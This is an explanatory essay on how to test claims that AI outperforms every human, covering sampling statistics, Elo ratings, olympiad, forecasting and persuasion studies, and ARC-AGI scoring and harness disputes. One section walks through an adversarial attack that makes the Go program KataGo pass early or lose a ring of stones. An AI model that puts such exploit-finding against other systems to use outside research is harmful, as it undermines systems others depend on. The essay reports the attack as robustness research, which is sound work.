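In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. They argue that evaluators should measure how much better a person or team does with the AI's help, rather than concentrate on whether AI beats people. In their view, benchmarks steer what developers build, so if success means that a system working alone beats a person working alone, developers will build replacements for workers and neglect skills such as asking good questions, admitting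 uncertainty and helping a partner learn.

They cite evidence that the two kinds of test can give different answers. One study found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the human-AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict what a complex model will do. In another, people and AI together judged the quality of medical and scientific evidence better than either did alone. But other research found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust.

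Kulveit and colleagues propose using solo benchmarks for cheap screening and simulated partners during development, and reserving tests with real participants for systems close to release. They warn that AI models simulating people probably understate human biases, fatigue and variety. Simulated people would be even less suitable as a human baseline, because the test would then compare one AI with another.

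Their argument is about what AI developers should aim for, and it doesn't invalidate a solo comparison. Someone who claims that a system outperforms every human still has to test the system alone. But a tester who has already recruited good experts could, with little extra effort, also have them work with the system on new tasks of equal difficulty. That would be a way to try the alternative standard that Genewein and colleagues considered, which is whether a system does any better with people's help than alone.

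## Reaching the best human: samples, champions and open challenges

One person who reliably beats a system at a task is enough to refute the claim that it outperforms everyone, but finding that person among 8.2 billion is hard. A random sample will almost certainly miss them, so testers look for champions instead. They could also offer a prize to anyone who beats the system.

### What a random sample can show

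Suppose a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, and let q be the share of humanity that would beat it. Each person in the sample loses with probability 1 − q, so all n of them lose with probability

(1 − q)^n

The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this probability 5%. If the true share were any larger, a clean sweep would be less likely than that. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

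q ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 people, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Even if the system beats all 1,000, about 25 million people worldwide could still beat it.

| People tested, all of whom lose | Upper bound on the share who would win | Number of people worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 25 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 250,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 2,500 |

Even if the tester tried as many people as live in Sweden, about 2,500 people who weren't tested could still beat the AI. Real samples are worse, because nobody has ever drawn a random sample of humanity. Online panels, for example, leave out everyone without an internet connection.

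Suppose that exactly one person could beat the system. In a random sample of n people from a population of N, each person's chance of being included is n/N. For a 95% chance of including that one person, the tester would need to sample 95% of humanity, or about 7.8 billion people. If 100 people could beat the system, the tester would still need about 3% of humanity, or 240 million people, for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

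A sample can still show roughly where a system stands among people. But Burnell and colleagues, who propose such a sample, say even a highly representative one is unlikely to capture the full range of human capabilities.

### Estimating the best person from a curve

A tester could instead measure a few thousand people, fit a curve to their scores, and calculate what the best person alive should score. IQ is the usual example. Publishers of IQ tests scale the scores to a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, the top person in 8.2 billion would have an IQ of about 195, which is about 6.33 standard deviations above the average.

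Test publishers set the IQ scale using samples of a few thousand people. In a sample of 2,000, only one person on average would score above 149, so the publisher has no data for anything near 195. And because the scale is defined by rank, "an IQ of 195" only means "one in 8.2 billion". A tester can't use it to work out how many problems that person could solve, which a comparison with a machine requires.

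The best human's raw score depends on the shape of the score distribution far from the average. A *fat tail* means that extreme scores are more common than a normal curve predicts, and a small sample can easily miss it. Suppose scores on a test follow a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, except that one person in 10,000 belongs to a group with the same average and a standard deviation of 30. A sample of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including nobody from this group, in which case the scores will fit a normal curve. Worldwide, the group has 820,000 members, and the best of them would score about 241, compared with a top score of about 195 if the group didn't exist.

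Groups like this probably exist for most skills, because a few people practise for decades while most never start. Testing 3,000 randomly chosen adults would be a poor way to estimate the pole vault record, because the sample would probably include no elite vaulters.

A test's ceiling can hide how good the top scorers are, while luck inflates their scores. Suppose 1,000 people have exactly the same ability, and random error shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 16 points above their true ability, and it would be higher still with more people. So the best score in a sample probably overstates the ability of the person who got it, while still being lower than the best person alive would score. Retesting the top scorers and counting only the second result removes most of the luck, but it doesn't account for people who weren't in the sample.

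### Champions and ratings

Competitions find strong players much more efficiently than samples do, because people who think they are good enter and the winners then play each other. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with two wins, one loss and three draws. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.

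Neither match was long enough to prove much statistically. When two equal players play three decisive games, one of them always wins at least two. A player equal to Lee would have won at least four of five games against him about 19% of the time. Longer records are more convincing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, a later Go program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. If its chance of winning was the same in every game, that chance was at least 86%, with 95% confidence.

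Chess and Go organisations use *Elo ratings* to combine many results into one number per player. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose a champion plays a program rated 400 points higher. The champion's expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09, which makes 9 points in 100 games. If the gap is 800 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01. Over 100 games the champion would get about one point, from a single win or two draws. ELF OpenGo's 86% corresponds to a lead of roughly 320 points.

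The expected score never reaches zero, so a much weaker player will occasionally win. The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 above C, then A must be 800 above C, even if A and C have never met. The best chess programs' ratings rely heavily on this assumption because those ratings come mostly from games against other programs.

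Champions are the right opponents when a test compares AI with the best human at each task. They are less useful when it compares AI with a single person across all tasks, because there is no championship for overall ability.

### The mathematics and programming olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Google said that IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, had graded its solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

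People at the contest disputed how official the grading of AI solutions was. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one of the markers describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Coordinators normally agree on marks using a confidential marking scheme, after hearing from the teams' leaders and from each other. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the contest, calls claims that AI solutions were "officially graded" misrepresentations at best, because consulting one or two coordinators is very different from using the channels that all the officials endorse. It proposes a controlled test with published conditions, set by an arbiter outside the companies.

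In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had scored 42 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu, which runs the app RedNote, said no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging process. Official judging would make Xiaohongshu's result stronger evidence than the disputed scores of 2025, but the claim that the judging was official comes from the company itself.

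Even if both scores are right, they don't show that the models are better than the best students. Alex Chui of the British team also scored 42 that week, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and a handful of students do so every year. Because 42 is the maximum score, the test can show only that nobody beat the models. In 2025 the companies described 35 points as a gold-medal performance. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, so the medal doesn't mean first place. In 2026 a gold medal required 29 points.

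The contest is also open only to people who haven't started university. Its top contestants are the best young problem solvers of their year, but a system that beat every contestant would still not have been compared with the best mathematicians in the world.

Grading is less open to dispute in programming contests, because a computer marks each solution by running it on hidden test cases. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where students compete in teams of three. The best human team solved 11. This result is stronger than a tie, and it came against teams rather than individuals, but the competitors were students too.

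### Persuasion and the search for its champions

Most skills have no world championship, so testers have to recruit champions from a related activity or run their own competition. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did both in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

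The researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue for and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best performer won £1,000, and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

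Hackenburg and colleagues held their own four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
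| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance. (The last row of the table compares them with the AI in the same experiment. Measured that way, they had been 6.0 points behind before the coaching.)

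These averages could hide an individual who is better than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, pulling extreme results towards the group average to correct for luck. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9. Without the correction, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI. But if all 318 had been as good as the AI, about 16 would have done so by chance, so the three were probably lucky.

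They then extrapolated from their curve for the tournament's top performers, which implies that 0.09% of such people would beat the AI. If these performers represent the most persuasive tenth of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, that is about 5,000 people. The estimate relies on a normal curve fitted to 87 people, so the true number could be zero or much larger.

The result also depends on how fast the AI is allowed to write. It sent an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness, whether or not they were accurate. The AI therefore seems to win by saying more in the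 time available. Because speed is a real advantage of the system, the full-speed result is a fair test of which side persuades better in a chat, but it is poor evidence that the AI makes better arguments.

The format also disadvantaged people because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Competitive debaters train to speak in front of judges, so the world's best persuaders by text message may be people who have never entered a debate, such as salespeople or negotiators. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such groups might do better.

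In a fourth experiment, people could give Save the Children some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21 pence over the control group, while fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 7 pence. People gave up real money, which makes the AI's advantage more credible. But the experiment also used text, so it doesn't show how the AI would compare with the same fundraisers face to face.

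### Forecasting contests

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest to predict world events, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

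Only months earlier, nine of ten professional forecasters had scored higher than every bot on a set of 99 questions. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the Cup, held that comparison from January to April 2026. It warns that individual rankings are imperfect, because luck is more likely to misplace someone when more individuals are compared, so it prefers to combine each side's forecasts into a team. The professional team won by 1.25 points, but the margin of error ran from a win by 4.87 to a loss by 2.37, so the contest was too close to call. In the previous test, in spring 2025, the bots had lost by 20 points.

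The bots may have overtaken the best people over the summer, or the Cup's human competitors may have been weaker than the ten professionals. The Cup result alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Hindustan Times notes that the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says AI's tournament successes are more like "exhibition results" than wins in stringent head-to-head contests. That concession is notable because the forecaster who wrote it works with one of the companies building such systems.

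Counting every entrant can also make a field look stronger than it is, because many may not be serious competitors. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3% of 1,130 people. But only 54 of those people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was below the median in that group.

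When many AI systems enter a contest, the best of them benefits from luck, just as the best person does. A tester should therefore choose one system before the contest or make the winner compete again. Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems, so it is less likely to have won the Cup by luck.

The Cup also covers only part of forecasting. Its questions resolve within about four months, so it doesn't test predictions years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI equals or beats top people on ordinary questions. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than the best people at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

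### How an amateur beat KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it in 2022. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could test KataGo's neural network on any position, but during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that prevented this and trained a new adversary against the repaired version. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo didn't detect the threat in time. It won 95.7% of its games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary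 still won 72% of games.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but people can learn the strategy it uses against KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used that strategy to beat KataGo without help from a computer, and won 14 of 15 games against another bot.

These results contradict the Elo assumption that players can be ranked on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Based only on its games against KataGo, the adversary would be rated about 540 points above it.

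KataGo's developer later added examples of such attacks to its training, which made the attack harder but did not stop it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the adversary won 56% of its games against the retrained program, again by capturing a ring of stones, although a larger one.

Whether KataGo "outperformed every human" at Go in 2022 therefore depends on how the claim is worded. KataGo ranked above everyone by results against a varied field of opponents, but an amateur with the right preparation had disproved the claim that nobody could reliably beat it. A program can be much stronger than every human on average and still have a weakness that lets a person win nearly every game.

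A match against a champion would probably not have revealed this weakness. Champions usually play their normal game and may know little about the machine. Kasparov, for example, had no recent Deep Blue games to study, while Deep Blue's team could study his whole career. Wang and colleagues found the weakness because they could play KataGo as often as they wanted.

The attack doesn't apply directly to tasks such as proving a theorem, where there is no opponent to trick. The closest equivalent is to search for problems that the system gets wrong and a person gets right.

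### A standing prize

A tester could offer a permanent prize to anyone who beats the system. The prize would reach people whom a sample would miss and an organiser wouldn't think to invite, such as an unknown amateur who has found a weakness.

The prize should require more than one win. If a system wins 99% of its games against strong players and 100 of them try once each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them wins. If a challenger has to win at least six games out of ten, each challenger's chance of succeeding by luck falls to about 1 in 5 billion. The organisers also need to keep the same version of the system available while the prize is open, because if the developer repairs weaknesses as people find them, later challengers face a different system.

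If the claim covers every task, challengers should be allowed to choose any task that has an objective score and falls within the terms of the claim. Humanity's Last Exam was a misleading measure of how much models knew because its questions were chosen from those that models failed, but choosing tasks this way is fair when looking for a counterexample.

What it means if nobody wins depends on how likely a capable person was to try. Suppose that, before the prize, a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody can beat the system. Suppose also that, if such people exist, there is a 60% chance that one of them will claim the prize within a year. If nobody does, the tester should lower the 50% to about 29%:

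0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

But if capable people would have claimed it with a probability of only 10%, the estimate barely moves, from 50% to 47%.

That probability may be low, and one reason is that entrants select themselves. They have to hear about the prize, believe they can win, and have time to enter. People who are unusually good at something without knowing it, or who are busy doing it for a living, will often stay away. The organisers should at least publish how many people entered and how long each tried, so that others can judge how serious the attempt was.

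Challengers also need time to practise against the system. The first version of KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues published their attack in late 2022. A prize offered in 2019 for beating KataGo might have gone unclaimed for three years, and many people would have concluded that nobody could win it. Practice doesn't always help, as the debaters' eight hours of coaching showed, but they might have needed months.

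The prize also has to compete with what the best people can earn elsewhere. Human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup shared $5,000, while Hindustan Times reports that a developer at one AI forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. Someone who can predict events better than any AI would have little financial reason to prove it in the Cup. To test a skill this lucrative, an organiser would probably need to offer millions, or pay selected experts to prepare whether or not they win.

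## Scoring a system beside people: the three versions of ARC-AGI

When a test compares people with a system, the scoring rule can matter as much as how well either of them did. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI began in 2019, and its designers have since changed the tasks, the human baseline and the scoring, so its history covers most of the choices a scorer has to make.

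### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed the first version of ARC-AGI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose Ann and Ben, who have never played anything similar, reach the same strength at a new card game, Ann after ten games and Ben after a thousand. Ann is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

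A system could therefore beat everyone at every task and still rank below a child if it needed a million times as much practice. That makes the definition a poor test of whether AI outperforms every human, though it works well for measuring how AI performs on tasks its developers didn't prepare it for.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, disputes this definition. It treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. Aguilera Briones worries that the ARC-AGI tests may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

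### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In one typical puzzle, the first grid in each pair has several shapes scattered on a black background, and the second keeps only the largest shape. The solver has to work out this rule from the examples, then apply it to a new grid and draw the result. Every puzzle has a different rule. The rules rely only on knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

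People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024, the best contest score was 53.5%. Models that reason at length before answering then made much faster progress. In ARC Prize's results table of November 2026, ten models scored exactly 98.5%. The identical scores suggest that all ten fail the same few puzzles, perhaps because those puzzles are ambiguous or faulty.

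Developers can evidently train a system to score high on ARC-AGI-1, as on other tests, without giving it much general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles with two guesses at each. Training it and producing its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The public puzzles are a weaker test than the private ones, and the company reported the result itself.

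ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules take several steps to work out. People need about five minutes per puzzle. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who averaged 60%, and kept only those that at least two people had solved. The best AI system scored about 3% in May 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, and in November its successor GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%.

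Those systems score far above the human average of 60% but below the 100% that people reach together, so whether they beat people depends on which figure is used. As with GPQA Diamond, the 100% follows from how the tasks were selected, so a system can at best equal it. The best individual's score lies between the two figures.

The foundation doubts that the later scores on both versions reflect learning during the test. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct ones, until few puzzles in the private set are unlike those it has trained on. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the model grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This shows that the model had seen ARC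 material, but not how much that helped.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the goal or what the keys do. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for the tutorials.

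The benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which are deliberately easier. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models, and the remaining 55 are fully private, for its contest. Official scores come from the semi-private games unless otherwise stated.

For the human baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and had them try 414 candidate games. Each session lasted 90 minutes, with a cutoff of 30 minutes per game. Ten people tried each game that made the final set, and at least two of them had to finish all its levels without help. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this threshold, so up to eight of the ten players may have failed any given game.

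In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto writes that humans "reliably score >90%", which overinterprets the 100% figure. A separate study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), asked 64 people to complete three of the public games each while thinking aloud, and recorded 144 successful runs out of a possible 192. Having to talk may have hurt their play, but these were also the easier games.

### Scoring one level

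Completing a level isn't enough for full marks, because the score also depends on how many actions the player used. If *h* is the number of actions the human reference player needed and *a* the number the system needed, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the reference player gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The designers square the ratio to penalise systems that blindly try everything. Only actions in the game count, so the time a system spends thinking between moves does not lower its score.

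Suppose ten people try a level and five finish it, in 12, 18, 24, 30 and 48 actions. A system finishes it in 36.

| Reference player | Actions | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 12 | 11% |
| Second-best | 18 | 25% |
| Median of those who finished | 24 | 44% |
| Slowest | 48 | full marks |

ARC Prize has used two of these reference players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that it used the second-best of the ten at the March launch. It gave no bonus for beating that player. By the April revision of the paper, it had switched to the "upper-median best" human, meaning the median finisher, or the slower of the middle two if the number of finishers is even.

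Claude Opus 4.6's published score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two versions. The easier reference probably explains some of the increase, but it can't explain everything, since GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

Because the median is taken only among those who finish, the reference player gets better as levels get harder. If all ten people finish an easy level, the reference is the sixth-best player, but if only four finish a hard one, it is the third-best. A score of 100% therefore represents different human standards on different levels, and the standard is higher than the typical participant's when some people don't finish.

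The level scores then go into a weighted average, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the reference player on the first three and fails the other two gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Under the April rules, a system can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by using fewer actions than the reference player, which can make up for using more actions on another level. (The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula squares that limit, which would allow 132%.) A game's total score cannot exceed 100%.

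Because of that ceiling, the overall score can't show how far ahead of people a system is, but the action counts can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting and with the harness that gave it the better score, used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra surpassed human parity by this measure, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

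This lead may be partly due to how the foundation paid people. Participants got a fixed fee of $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. They earned nothing for using fewer actions, and they had a reason to hurry, since solving a game quickly left time for another. If pressing a key to see what happens takes one second and working it out takes thirty, it makes sense to press the key. Astra had no such pressure. A tester could measure this effect by giving people unlimited time and paying them for every action they save.

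The result also does not show whether Astra beats the best people. In the example above, the best player needs half as many actions as the median player, so a system with Astra's average lead would roughly tie with her. ARC Prize already records the fewest actions any tester used on each level. Comparing Astra with that record would be a fairer test of the best-at-each-task claim, although the record comes from only about ten people per game.

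### Why one model got two scores

In March the foundation said its official leaderboard would use no harness, because it wanted to measure the AI and not the human intelligence that went into designing a system for the test. It had good evidence from a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while looking at three of the public games. The foundation tried this harness on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves.

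After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI objected in July to ARC Prize's setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so it had to start thinking again at every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material when its memory filled up, which OpenAI calls compaction. The model scored 38.3% in that run, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI wrote "tripled" in its title, so the two runs probably used different sets of games.

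Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings open to every customer were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

By September, ARC Prize was running both kinds of test. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features, which for Astra meant compaction and keeping its hidden reasoning between moves.

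| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

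One argument for counting the harness as part of the system is that nobody uses a bare model. Customers can buy Astra with these features, and a claim about what AI can do should cover the AI that people can buy. Another argument is that the people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning gives the model a handicap that no person had.

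The case against is that engineers can put their own solutions into a harness, so that its score measures their work. The Duke result shows that this happens, and the same risk is why self-reported scores need care. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's 99.95% with the company's harness to the model's official 30.16%. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another system for playing the games, notes that outsiders can't obtain the semi-private set. Strands therefore presumably used the easier public games, which its engineers could study.

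The 99.9% score with the adapter is the better figure for a comparison with people, because the adapter's features contain nothing about ARC-AGI and worked on games that OpenAI's engineers hadn't seen. The 62.7% is useful for comparing models from several companies under identical conditions. A tester could allow a harness but require its designers to submit it before they see the tasks, then check that it helps on all kinds of task.

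Even that wouldn't catch a developer who trained the model itself on similar games. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize credited better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, as Ning says, but they don't prove it.

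The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December 2026 report on a small news site, gives standard-harness scores for several newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With its adapter, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, ahead of the 97.72% that ARC Prize's table gives Fable 5.2, presumably also with an adapter. The table doesn't name the harness, so someone who read only the table wouldn't know that Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one.

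### Attempts, tools, time and cost

Harnesses are only one of the conditions that differed between the two sides on ARC-AGI-3.

| | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | one per game, may restart a level | may restart a level |
| Tools | none | its own notes, or the provider's features |
| Time | up to 30 minutes per game | no penalty for thinking |
| Actions | no stated limit | five times the human median per level |
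| Cost per game | about $13 per attempt | about $340 to $475 for the two headline runs |

The limit on actions hardly affects the score, because a system that needs more than five times the median number of actions would score less than 4% for the level anyway. Restarts matter more, since each one counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

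Each headline score was also the best of six effort settings on its harness. The choice of setting made little difference with the adapter, where every setting scored at least 96.7%. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a tester who had to choose one setting in advance might have reported a much lower score.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to model the patrols. People had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together. A fair comparison would give the same programming tools to people who can use them.

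People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize puts a human attempt at $12.78 before bonuses. If only two players in ten solve a game, each solution costs about $69 including bonuses, while Astra's cheaper headline run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize also gives a comparison that counts only the electricity a brain would use, which costs less than a tenth of a cent per attempt. That comparison isn't very useful, because nobody can hire a person at that price and OpenAI's prices cover much more than power.

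A cost limit can keep systems off a leaderboard. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and all of Astra's runs in September cost more than that. Contest entries had a budget of just $50 for 120 puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

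GPT-6.2 scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. Faisal reports that the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Counting actions won't be enough to score these tasks, and to set a human baseline, the designers will have to find people who can invent something on demand.

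## Putting many tasks on one scale

A single-person comparison needs an overall score, unlike the best-at-each-task comparison, which treats every task separately. A tester might have to combine 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 96.4% on GPQA Diamond and 35 points out of 42 at a mathematics olympiad. Averaging these scores directly doesn't work well, because ten points on an easy test and ten points on a hard one can represent very different amounts of ability. Researchers have instead averaged scores over a list of mental abilities, used a statistical model to estimate ability and difficulty together, and measured tasks by how long they take people.

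### An average over ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by looking for groups of tests whose scores correlate across people. For example, if people who do well on tests of remembering stories also tend to do well on tests of remembering lists, both tests probably draw on the same ability.

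The theory gave them ten domains. Each is worth 10 points, so the total is a simple average expressed as a percentage:

AGI score = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀, with each d between 0 and 10

| Domain | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | algebra, probability | 4 | 10 |
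| On-the-spot reasoning | working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | rearranging a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retelling a recent story | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
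| Speed | reacting, scanning a page | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so 57% describes the AI of that time.

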